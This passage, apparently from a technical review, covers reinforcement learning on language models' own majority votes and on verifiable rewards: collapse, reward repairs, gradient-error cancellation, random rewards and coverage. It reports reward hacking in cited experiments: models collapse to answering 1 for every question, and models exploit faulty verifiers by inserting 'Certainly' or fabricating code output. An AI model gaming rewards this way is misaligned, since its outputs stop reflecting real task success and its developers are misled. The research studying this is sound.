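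This behaviour earns the highest possible reward, because if every sample for every question ends with the answer 1, every sample matches the majority vote. Shafayat and colleagues point out that the objective rewards only consistency, so a constant answer is optimal, and on hard problems it may be easier to learn than mathematics. Training on MATH for more than two passes also led to collapse, as did training the larger Qwen3-14B-Base on the DAPO problems.

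The convergence theorem doesn't predict that the model will answer 1 to every question. Under its assumptions, a question with a correct majority would become more reliably correct, and a wrong majority would harm only its own question. For every answer to become 1, majority votes that had been right must have changed, which breaks the first assumption. Majority training can therefore entrench the model's most common mistakes and, if it goes on long enough, replace correct majorities with an answer unrelated to the question.

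### Fixed labels and small sets of questions

Shafayat and colleagues prevented the second kind of failure by having the base model vote once on every problem and using the winning answers as fixed labels throughout training. This kept training stable and gave results comparable to those with continually updated votes. A model that answers 1 to everything is then rewarded only on problems whose label is 1. Keeping the judge fixed had a similar effect in Zhu and colleagues' safety experiment. But if a fixed label is wrong, correct answers to that problem are never rewarded.

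A few labelled problems can also be used to decide when to stop training. In Shafayat and colleagues' runs, accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all the test sets. Holding out 1% of the DAPO problems, and using their answers as a small external signal, was enough to find a point close to the peak.

Training on few problems also stabilises the model. He and colleagues trained the 1.7B model for 600 steps on sets of between 32 and 16,384 problems. It remained stable with 128 problems or fewer, but with 512 or more the reward rose while accuracy fell. It was also stable when trained only on the 40 problems of AMC 2023. This helps explain TTRL's good results, since most of the benchmarks it trained on were small.

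Shafayat et al. suggest that on a small set of problems the votes soon become unanimous and the updates stop. This is consistent with GRPO, where every advantage is zero when all the samples earn the same reward. On a large set, the samples still disagree on some problems, so training keeps pushing the model toward agreement. He et al. instead propose that a model trained on a small set learns isolated facts about a few problems without changing its general behaviour. They support this with the finding that the model moved about twice as far from its starting point with 512 problems as with 32. The two explanations are compatible, since a model that stops updating also stops moving.

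Stability doesn't mean that the labels are right. He et al. picked 32 problems on which a wrong answer won a vote over 64 samples with a share of more than 40%. After 100 steps of training, the majority answers were all still wrong, and the samples were converging on them. The model nevertheless improved on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, because a wrong label can still produce useful updates, for instance by penalising other wrong answers.

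### Repairs that rely on agreement

Several methods are meant to make the votes more reliable without outside information. The simplest is to leave out questions with small majorities. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on only the third of the DAPO problems with the largest majorities, it didn't collapse over three passes through the data. It reached about the same accuracy as a model trained on the full set with true answers.

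Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, make this choice separately for each vote. They treat the leading answer as correct only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points; otherwise, they treat no answer as correct. They also penalise answers with less than 12.5% of the votes, but only if the model was at least as uncertain as usual while writing them. This condition is meant to avoid penalising answers that are rare but correct.

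Their argument for abstaining is that GRPO exaggerates weak votes. If a share f of the samples matches the label, each of them gets an advantage of √((1 − f)/f), which is 3 when f is 10% but only 0.8 when f is 60%. But a weak vote has fewer matching samples, and its update as a whole is smaller. By Bay and Yearick's formula, the size of the whole update is proportional to √(f(1 − f)), which is 0.30 when f is 10% and 0.49 when f is 60%.

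With 32 samples per vote, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 49.3% on five benchmarks under this method and 41.6% under TTRL. Most of the difference came from the Minerva benchmark, where TTRL broke down during training. On the other four, the method's average lead was 2.8 points, nearly all of it from AIME 2025, where it scored 26.9% and TTRL scored 16.8%. With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, Yan and colleagues found that the method did worse than TTRL on Minerva.

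*RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2025) treats every distinct answer as a possible label instead of choosing one, and gives more weight to answers with more votes. If no answer gets at least three of 16 votes, the method counts all the samples as wrong and makes each less likely. It also gives smaller updates to questions on which the base model's samples disagreed, using weights that stay fixed during training. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 14,000 DAPO problems and averaged its accuracy over six benchmarks.

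| Training labels | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 38.0% |
| TTRL | 42.2% |
| Majority votes, easy questions only | 42.8% |
| Majority votes fixed in advance | 43.1% |
| RESTRAIN | 51.0% |
| True answers | 51.4% |

RESTRAIN's near-tie with training on true answers depends on two science benchmarks, where RESTRAIN scored higher. On the four mathematics benchmarks, which are closer to the training problems, it averaged 46.1%, compared with 49.0% for training on true answers. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the gap across all six benchmarks was 3.8 points. The method is also sensitive to its settings. Raising the penalty threshold from three votes to five lowered accuracy significantly, and training collapsed without the weighted labels. Good settings would be difficult to find without an answer key, since Yu and colleagues compared settings by benchmark accuracy.

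None of these repairs corrects a self-consistent error. Suppose all 16 samples for the car question give 45. A filter for large majorities keeps the question because the vote is unanimous. The rule of Yan and colleagues counts 45 as correct because it has all the votes and no runner-up. Every sample then earns the same reward, so every advantage is zero. In RESTRAIN, 45 is the only possible label and has far more than three votes, so no penalty applies and the advantages are again zero. The question gets a large weight if the base model was also unanimous, but that weight multiplies an update of zero. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for using the whole answer distribution instead of only the winner, but here the distribution contains only one answer. A program that checks the answers, as in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement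 Learning* (2026), could change the result of a vote because it adds information from outside the samples.

If one sample in 16 does give the correct answer, 40, these methods make that answer rarer. In TTRL it gets an advantage of −3.87, while each of the fifteen wrong samples gets +0.26. The rule of Yan and colleagues produces the same numbers, since only two different rewards occur and GRPO rescales them. In RESTRAIN, the update from the label 40 is exactly opposite in direction to the update from the label 45. It cancels part of the 45 update but can't reverse it, because 45 has more votes and therefore more weight.

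## Why many wrong labels can still teach the right thing

Training a model on its own majority votes has corrected its answers to questions outside the training set, even though a majority vote gives no new information about the question it labels. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps on majority answers, only about a third of which were correct. They tested it on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, almost none of which appear in the training data. The base model's majority answer over 64 samples was wrong on 66 of these problems. After training, the majority answer was right on 13 of the 66 (20%), whereas redrawing the samples without further training corrected about 7% of wrong majorities. Three of the 68 majorities that had been right became wrong.

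Analyzing each question separately, as the theorem in the previous section does, can't explain these corrections. Wang and colleagues consider many questions together and derive an upper bound on the trained model's error. The bound includes the share of questions whose majority answer is wrong, which neither more questions nor more samples will reduce. But the bound has to hold even if all the wrong labels mislead the model in the same way. Wilson and colleagues argue that wrong labels usually mislead it in unrelated ways, so their effects mostly cancel when one training step combines hundreds of questions.

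### How errors add up in a batch

A *gradient* is a list of numbers, one per model parameter, that gives the direction to shift the parameters to increase some quantity fastest. In GRPO, each question contributes a gradient based on its samples' rewards, and the algorithm shifts the shared parameters along the sum of these gradients over a batch. Wilson and colleagues compare two such sums for the same samples. The majority update uses rewards from votes, and the true update uses rewards from an answer key. The two updates differ only because of questions where the majority answer is wrong.

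The majority update can be split into two parts. One part lies along the true update and is 1 − β times as long, so β measures how much of the useful step is missing. The other part is at right angles to the true update, and this is the sideways error. If R is the length of the sideways error divided by the length of the true update, the cosine of the angle between the two updates is

(1 − β) / √((1 − β)² + R²).

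A cosine of 1 means the updates point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. A shorter step mostly slows training, while an error in the step's direction changes what the model learns.

The size of R depends on how much the gradients reinforce one another. If B gradients of equal length point in unrelated directions, their sum is only about √B times as long as one of them. If they all point the same way, it is B times as long. For gradients of equal length, the *alignment* ρ is the average cosine between pairs, and the squared length of the sum is

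B × s² × (1 + (B − 1)ρ),

where s is the length of one gradient. When lengths differ, s is their root mean square and ρ gives longer gradients more weight. Applying this formula to the errors and to the true gradients gives

R² = ε × (sₑ² / s²) × (1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ).

Here B is the number of questions in the batch and ε is the share with a wrong label. The true gradients have length s and alignment ρ, and the sideways errors from wrongly labelled questions have length sₑ and alignment ρₑ.

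Suppose 40% of the labels in a batch of 256 questions are wrong. Assume that each error is as long as a true gradient, β is zero, and the true gradients have an alignment of 0.02. The sum of the true gradients is then about 39.5 times as long as a single gradient. If the roughly 102 errors are unrelated, their sum is about 10 times as long as a single error, so R is 0.26 and the cosine is 0.97. If the errors have an alignment of 0.045, their sum is about 24 times as long as a single error, so R is 0.60 and the cosine is 0.86.

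| Questions in the batch | Cosine with unrelated errors | Cosine with errors aligned at 0.045 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 256 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| 4,096 | 0.998 | 0.86 |

A larger batch removes unrelated errors because the true gradients soon add up faster than the errors do. Aligned errors eventually grow as fast as the true gradients, so R levels off at ε(sₑ/s)√(ρₑ/ρ), which is 0.6 in this example.

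A hundred wrong labels might come from unrelated mistakes, such as a dropped minus sign in one problem, a miscounted case in another and a misread condition in a third, so their gradients would have little in common. But if a batch contained a hundred versions of the car question, and the model labelled each with the mean of the two speeds, the wrong labels would all reward the same faulty method.

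### Measurements on five models

The formula holds for any batch, so only measurement can show whether real errors are aligned. Wilson and colleagues computed a gradient for every sample, compressed it to 65,536 numbers, and reweighted the same gradients for each type of reward. They split the questions in half and compared the updates from each half. The cosine between the two true updates was only 0.37 to 0.84, because most of each gradient is specific to its question. The majority update from one half matched the true update from the other about as well as the two true updates matched each other.

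The estimate of the cosine for a very large batch corrects for this variation between questions. It equals X/√(YZ), where X is the cosine between a majority update and a true update from different halves, Y is the cosine between two true updates, and Z is the cosine between two majority updates. Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.

| Model | Two true updates | Majority and true update | Large-batch estimate (95% interval) |
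|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.84 | 0.83 | 1.00 (0.99 to 1.01) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1.00 (0.97 to 1.04) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.01 (0.97 to 1.02) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.00 (0.92 to 1.07) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.44 | 0.40 | 1.01 (0.94 to 1.07) |

The evidence is strongest for the smallest Qwen model. The interval for Llama-3.2-3B still includes a cosine of 0.92, an angle of about 23 degrees.

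On Qwen3-4B-Base, the true gradients had an average pairwise cosine of 0.022 on questions with a correct majority and 0.007 on questions with a wrong majority. The errors averaged below 0.001 in both groups, about the same as for random rewards.

These comparisons include only questions that the model answered correctly in some samples and wrongly in others. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, this left out 92 of 256 questions, mostly ones with no correct sample among 16. A vote can still reward a wrong answer on such questions. When Wilson and colleagues included them, the large-batch estimate was 0.985 (0.94 to 1.07), but R for the first batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75. Errors on questions with no correct sample may therefore also cancel, though this would take a larger batch.

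The two kinds of reward may agree partly because of format. About a third of the model's first samples had no final answer that the program could read, and both kinds of reward gave these samples zero. A wrong label can therefore still teach the model to end its solution with a readable answer.

### Random and rule-based mistakes

To separate the number of errors from their pattern, Wilson and colleagues corrupted the true rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. In one test, they reversed a share of the rewards at random. With 30% reversed, a correct sample earns 0.7 on average and a wrong one 0.3. The difference falls from 1 to 0.4, so the average update keeps its direction but has 40% of its length. In another test, they reversed the same share by length, taking rewards away from the longest correct samples and giving them to the shortest wrong ones.

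| Share of rewards reversed | Large-batch cosine, reversed at random | Large-batch cosine, reversed by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The 1.04 is too noisy for a reliable interval. With 30% of rewards reversed by length, the update points slightly away from the true one. These percentages are shares of individual rewards, whereas the earlier 40% was a share of labels. A wrong label corrupts only some of a question's rewards, because any wrong sample that doesn't match it still correctly earns zero. On the same samples, majority voting gave the wrong reward only 7.5% of the time.

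Wilson and colleagues conclude that the alignment of errors, rather than their number, determines whether a model's own labels can replace verification, but their results suggest that alignment alone isn't enough. A learned reward model made more aligned errors than the length-based reversals did, yet its large-batch cosine was 0.98. The formula also depends on the size of the errors, and the part of a shared error that lies along the true update changes only the length of the step.

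Full training runs also show that the pattern of errors matters. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on decimal arithmetic with a deliberately faulty verifier. Random mistakes slowed learning but barely changed the final accuracy. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models learned to add the word, and their accuracy levelled off too early. When the trigger word was "python", they learned to write code-like text with made-up output, and their accuracy fell to nearly zero. Some patterns led to collapse even though the verifier accepted very few wrong answers at the start.

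### The effect of a question's own label

A wrong label that cancels out across the batch could still do harm on its own question, but the other questions' gradients limit this harm because they also change the model's answers to that question. In a test with eight questions on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small step along a question's own gradient changed its output less than twice as much as a step along another question's gradient. In a batch of 64 or more, the other questions' gradients together far outweigh the question's own.

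Wilson and colleagues estimate that on two Qwen3 models, in batches of 64 to 128, a question's own gradient accounts for 0.09% to 0.38% of the change in its output. On Llama-3.2-3B, in a batch of 64, it accounts for 0.83%. Their measure of change grows with the square of the step, which makes small contributions look even smaller. Taking square roots gives about 3% to 9%, still a small part of the total.

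In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong for 76 of the questions in the comparison. According to the gradients, a small step along the update based on majority answers would make correct answers more likely on 82% of those 76 questions. Almost all of this benefit came from the other questions in the batch.

The share is larger in small batches, reaching nearly 10% with eight questions on the 1.7B model. When a model trains on a single question, that question's label determines the whole update. This fits the experiments by He and colleagues in which the leading answer to a single repeated problem always kept its lead.

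### Where true labels stay ahead

The agreement between updates applies to single steps from the same version of the model. Over a whole run, true labels gave better results. After 20 steps, training on majority answers had raised Qwen3-4B-Base's single-sample accuracy on MATH-500 by 23.7 percentage points, compared with 26.2 for true labels. But accuracy under a vote of 64 samples rose only from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority answers, while it reached 84.5% with true labels. Most of the gain from majority training therefore came from making already common correct answers more likely, and a smaller part came from changing wrong majority answers to correct ones.

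Small shared errors may explain part of the gap. Between steps 3 and 11, errors from different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, compared with 0.40 for the true updates. The accumulated error grew slightly faster than it would have if the errors had been unrelated. These training runs lasted only 26 steps and used one model, so they can't show whether aligned errors build up before the collapses that other researchers saw after hundreds of steps.

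Keeping the labels up to date also mattered. At step 20, labels from the base model were nearly as accurate as new votes (33% correct compared with 35%), but they produced only 63% of the useful part of the true update, while new votes produced 98%. Fixed labels had kept training stable for Shafayat and colleagues, so a developer may have to accept slower learning to keep training stable.

Wilson and colleagues expect majority training to fail when many questions lead a model to the same misconception, or when the model is trained on the same questions repeatedly and its errors accumulate. They haven't tested a naturally occurring misconception. Their length-based reversals show that shared errors can redirect an update, but not how often real training data contain such errors.

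### Improvement from random rewards

Higher accuracy after training doesn't prove that the labels were useful, because some models improve even with meaningless rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five kinds of reward. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 49.4% before training.

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The true answer | 29.1 |
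| The base model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong majority answer, using only questions with wrong majorities | 24.1 |
| Nothing about the sample: each had a 50% chance | 21.4 |
| Any final answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Most of the gain from majority labels on this model and benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the labels were good. The same caution applies to the large gains Zuo and colleagues reported for Qwen2.5-Math models. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the models' training data, true labels had a clear advantage. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly gained little from random rewards or got worse.

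Random rewards work differently from majority labels. Wilson and colleagues found that an update from random rewards had a cosine near zero with the true update, regardless of batch size. The advantages also average to zero, so it is puzzling that random rewards help at all.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to *clipping*, a safeguard in GRPO that stops rewarding further increases once a token's probability has risen by more than a set fraction, typically 20%. A rare token can rise that far, but a token at 85% can't, because its probability would exceed 100%. The safeguard therefore holds back rare tokens more than common ones and strengthens habits the model already has. One such habit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B is writing Python code while reasoning, without running it. Its solutions with code are more accurate than those without, and under random rewards their share rose from 65% to over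 90%. Making the model start with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the role of clipping. In their runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often improved without it. They argue that random rewards do less damage when most samples are correct. If k of G samples are correct, the average damage by their measure is k(G − k)/G. But this equals the total advantage that true rewards would have given the correct samples, so the formula can explain why strong models train more steadily but not why they improve.

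Memorised test questions are another possible cause. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards steadily improved the Qwen model. On MATH-500, training might therefore have helped it retrieve answers it had already seen.

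Memorised answers can't be the whole explanation, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) also reports gains on newly generated problems. Mao, Yu and colleagues took two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its main pre-training and the other from shortly afterwards, when it had begun training on more selected data. They trained both on the same samples with the same random rewards. When the samples came from the later version, that version's accuracy rose by an average of 13.7 points and the earlier version's by 2.9. Only the starting model differed, so the gap must come from what each model could already do.

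In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%. The instruction may have prompted useful habits that random updates sometimes strengthened. But the effect was unreliable. With ordinary questions and each model's own samples, the average change across 12 later versions ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. Identifying the successful runs also requires true answers.

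## What training on verified answers adds and what it loses

Rewards based on majority votes, or even random rewards, can raise a model's accuracy, but they don't depend on whether an answer is right. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards only answers that a verifier accepts. The remaining limit is that the model must produce a correct answer in at least one of its samples. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether RLVR teaches models to solve new problems or only makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve with enough attempts.

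### One attempt and many attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with up to 1,024 samples per problem. The trained models solved more problems with a single sample, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of samples. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 samples.

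They also followed Qwen2.5-7B through a GRPO run on 2,000 competition problems, testing it on those problems and on 821 new ones from the same collection. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 sample | Training problems, 256 samples | New problems, 1 sample | New problems, 256 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
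| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 steps brought most of the improvement on new problems and lowered coverage by less than one point. Most of the loss came over the next 300 steps, when coverage of the new problems fell by 4.4 points. During those steps, single-sample accuracy rose by another 16.4 points on the training problems but by only 3.2 on the new ones.

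A trained model mostly solves problems that its base model can also solve. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Among about fifty programming problems, another trained model solved one that its base model had missed but failed on four that its base model had solved.

Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that the base models already contain all the reasoning paths of the trained models. To test this, they took 16 of the trained model's solutions to each of two AIME problems and computed each solution's probability under the base model. The solutions resembled those the base model is most likely to write, but two problems are too few to support a claim about all reasoning.

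### Questions gained and lost

Total coverage can hide changes in which questions a model solves. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) therefore compared models question by question in *The Invisible Leash?*, drawing the same number of samples from each model. A question is *preserved* if both models answer it correctly at least once, *gained* if only the trained model does, *lost* if only the base model does, and *unsolved* if neither does. They drew 4,096 or 8,192 samples for each mathematics question and 1,024 or 2,048 for each question on other subjects.

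| Trained model | Preserved | Gained | Lost | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Chance alone moves some questions between these groups. If each sample has a one in 8,192 chance of solving a question, 8,192 samples will include a correct answer 63% of the time. Two identical models would therefore disagree about that question in nearly half of comparisons, but they would gain and lose questions about equally often. The split of 48 to 175 for ProRL-1.5B-v2 is far too uneven to be due to chance, but chance could explain the split of 16 to 23 for the Phi-4 model.

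The ratio of losses to gains also depends on how many questions the base model could already solve. The base model for ProRL solved 2,563 of the 3,404 questions, about three times as many as it missed. Training lost 6.8% of the questions the base model had solved and gained 5.7% of those it had missed. This was a net loss, but the ratio of more than three losses to each gain makes gains look rarer than they were.

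ProRL reports both gains and losses on Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles that a program can generate and check. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved with one sample and with the largest number of samples tested.

| Task | Base, 1 sample | ProRL, 1 sample | Largest number of samples | Base | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring | 12 | 96 | 2,048 | 100 | 100 |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 0 | 88 | 4,096 | 90 | 100 |
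| arc_1d, finding the rule that changes a row of digits | 1 | 4 | 2,048 | 57 | 68 |
| boxnet, planning how to move boxes | 2 | 10 | 16,384 | 35 | 49 |
| Counting animals' legs | 4 | 28 | 1,024 | 40 | 30 |
| Naming family relationships | 14 | 84 | 1,024 | 100 | 88 |

On hard graph colouring, training made the model far more reliable without extending what it could eventually solve. With 20 points to colour, ProRL was still ahead at 4,096 samples, but the base model had risen from 41% at 1,024 samples to 90% and would probably have caught up with more. The best evidence of extended coverage is boxnet, where ProRL's lead grew slightly between 4,096 and 16,384 samples. Wu and colleagues suggest that training helped the model combine steps it could already do separately. It may instead have learned the required answer format, since ProRL had trained on Reasoning Gym puzzles. Wu and colleagues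 corrected many formatting differences before scoring, but may have missed some.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with either supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce written solutions, or DAPO, a variant of GRPO. With 256 samples per question, supervised fine-tuning maintained or increased coverage on all six mathematics benchmarks, while DAPO reduced it on four. On Minerva, DAPO scored higher with one sample (40.8% versus 36.0%), but supervised fine-tuning scored higher with 256 (66.9% versus 55.2%).

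A written solution can show the model steps that it rarely or never takes, while a verifier only accepts or rejects what the model has written. Yue and colleagues found a similar contrast with distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger model. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had higher coverage than its base model at every number of samples tested.

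### Solutions that are possible but out of reach

In principle, a language model can produce any text that fits within its length limit, because converting scores into probabilities never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. Training therefore can't make a correct solution possible, because it already was. But a solution that depends on ten choices with a probability of 1% each would appear about once in 10^20 samples, so nobody would ever find it by sampling.

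Even the theoretical guarantee fails in these experiments. Yue and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both used a common sampling setting that drops the least likely tokens at each step, up to about 5% of the total probability. A solution that needs one of the dropped tokens can't appear, however many samples they draw.

Wu and colleagues therefore define a question as accessible only if the model's chance of solving it with one sample exceeds some threshold. When 8,192 samples contain no correct answer, this chance could be one in 10,000 or one in a trillion. Training that raised it from one in a trillion to one in ten would give the model an ability that is new for any practical purpose, even though the chance was never zero. Much of the disagreement about whether RLVR creates new abilities comes from confusing a nonzero chance of solving a question with a chance high enough to be useful.

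This also makes the loss of coverage harder to explain. Suppose training followed the idealised update that He and colleagues analysed for majority votes, but rewarded only correct samples and treated each question separately. With a multiplier of 20, a success rate of 0.1% would rise to about 2%, and coverage with 100 samples from 10% to 86%. Wu and colleagues prove that coverage can't fall under this kind of update, so the losses must come from differences between it and real training.

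Two differences could account for the losses. Real training uses only a few samples per question, so it may never reward a rare correct answer. It also changes parameters that all questions share, so if one method earns the reward on most training questions, the model may start to use it on questions that need another.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) supports the idea that the choice of training questions matters. Over repeated passes through the data, some problems that the base model had missed in 256 samples became solvable, but a larger number of previously solvable problems no longer were. Restricting updates to problems with no correct answer among eight samples raised coverage above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks, while updates from problems that the model solved more often could lower coverage. Plain GRPO makes no update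 from eight wrong samples, so these gains require either a correct sample on a later attempt or a training method that also learns from failures.

### Training for longer

NVIDIA's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) paper argues that earlier experiments covered too few subjects and stopped too early for the model to explore. Its method runs for thousands of steps and modifies GRPO to keep the samples varied. It lets rare tokens gain probability more easily, replaces groups in which every sample gets the same reward, and penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy. It periodically replaces that copy with the current model so that the penalty doesn't keep tying the model to its starting point. The paper reports that, after long training, the model could solve some problems that the base model had missed even with extensive sampling.

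The question-by-question comparison partly supports them. Of the 48 questions that ProRL-1.5B-v2 gained, 39 were outside mathematics, where the base model had more room to improve. But ProRL-1.5B-v2 also lost 175 questions, more than any other model in the comparison. The first version of ProRL had gained 36 and lost 163. ProRL and *The Invisible Leash?* share four authors, and their findings are compatible, since a model can learn to solve new problems while losing the ability to solve others.

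NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that ProRL stopped improving after thousands of training steps and sometimes began to get worse. BroRL draws more samples for each problem instead of training for longer. Yue and colleagues had tried this on a smaller scale, raising the number from 8 to 32. Coverage improved slightly, but it still fell below the base model's when both models were given enough attempts at each problem.

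### Correct answers by luck

A model that gets thousands of attempts may also reach a correct answer by luck. An AIME problem has 1,000 possible answers, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) that such successes make base models look better than they are. They propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts a sample only if its answer is correct and its chain of thought is correct and complete.

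One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by DAPO, using an 8-billion-parameter model to check the reasoning in each solution several times. The base model caught up as the number of samples grew when only the final answer had to be correct, but when the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of samples up to 1,024. The advantage was less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, and training brought no improvement on Minerva.

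Wen and colleagues also show why rewarding the final answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose 30% of a model's solutions use sound reasoning and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the rest use faulty reasoning and reach it 10% of the time. In a large group of samples, the average GRPO advantage is +1.18 for a sound solution and −0.51 for a faulty one, so training favours sound reasoning. This happens only if sound reasoning is more likely than faulty reasoning to reach the right answer. If a faulty shortcut gives the right answer on most training problems, training will reinforce it.

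Lucky answers probably explain part of the base models' advantage on AIME, but they can't explain all the losses. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to GSM8K problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and for 23 of the trained model's 25. On the hardest AIME 2024 problems that the models solved, they found one for 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, respectively. The samples are small, but the base model's rare successes were not mostly luck.

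Programming problems are a better check, because an incorrect program is unlikely to pass a whole set of tests by accident. Across three sets of these problems, Wu and colleagues found that the first version of ProRL gained 16 problems and lost 37. The CoT-Pass@K results also depend on an imperfect judge, which may reject a correct solution for skipping steps. If base models skip steps more often, part of the trained model's lead comes from explaining its work more fully.

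### New skills built from old ones

Training might also enable a model to solve new problems by teaching it to combine skills it already has. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this with made-up functions that transform strings of letters. A model first learned to predict the output of each function separately. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for correctly applying one function to the output of another. Afterwards it could combine new pairs of functions and apply longer chains than any in the training. The skill also carried over to a different task in which the model knew only the individual steps. Training the model to reproduce text from the same data had none of these effects.

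The model learned to combine skills only when the training problems required it. In a post about the same experiments, Yuan and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on single functions made the model better at those functions but didn't teach it to chain them. *OMEGA* (2025) found much the same in mathematics, where models often scored above 69% on two separate skills but usually failed when a problem needed both. By contrast, *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first, and models trained on these pairs did better on chains of three problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks also improves the individual skills.

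*Select and Improve* (2026) found a case in which knowing the individual skills wasn't enough. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five algebra problems improved the model if it had first seen worked examples of two-part chains, but not if it had seen only single problems. This result may differ from the string experiment because the training chains were longer. A chain of three to five parts is harder to complete by chance than a two-step chain, so a model training on the longer chains may seldom earn a reward.

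In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) directly compared training with repeated sampling. They trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings using known rules, so they could check every step. One rule might replace "ae" with "c", and another might replace "bc" with "a". The model had to reduce a long string to a single target letter within 256 tokens. On harder problems, applying one rule at a time took too many tokens, so the model needed valid shortcuts, such as replacing "bae" with "a" in one step.

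Even with 1,024 samples per problem, the base model solved only 17.5% of 80 test problems, and none of the 32 in the two hardest groups. After reinforcement learning, the model could reliably solve such problems within 16 samples. It first got better at applying single rules, then discovered shortcuts and reused them. It could practise on easier problems that the base model already solved fairly often, so it didn't need to find a complete solution to a hard problem by chance.

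Rejection sampling with fine-tuning improved faster than GRPO at first but then levelled off, and it produced many more invalid shortcuts because it discards failed samples. Suppose two of eight samples succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one of the successes and four of the six failures. Fine-tuning on the successes teaches the model to copy the shortcut. GRPO also uses the failures, and it makes the shortcut less likely because the shortcut appears in 67% of failures but only 50% of successes.

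Abdulsalam and colleagues found the same effect in Qwen3-4B, which they trained to simplify logic circuits. Within 16 samples, the trained model could reach short solutions that the base model rarely produced in 1,024. Some of the shortcuts also worked with new variables and on a type of problem that the training had never required. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that RLVR never extends coverage. But the tasks were designed so that a few reusable shortcuts would solve many problems, and ordinary mathematics may have fewer.

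Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons missed such gains because they used tasks on which the base model already had high coverage. Their argument fits ProRL's results in mathematics, where the base model had already solved 91% of the questions, so training could add at most 136. It doesn't explain why trained models fail some questions they could solve before training.

### Training objectives that preserve coverage

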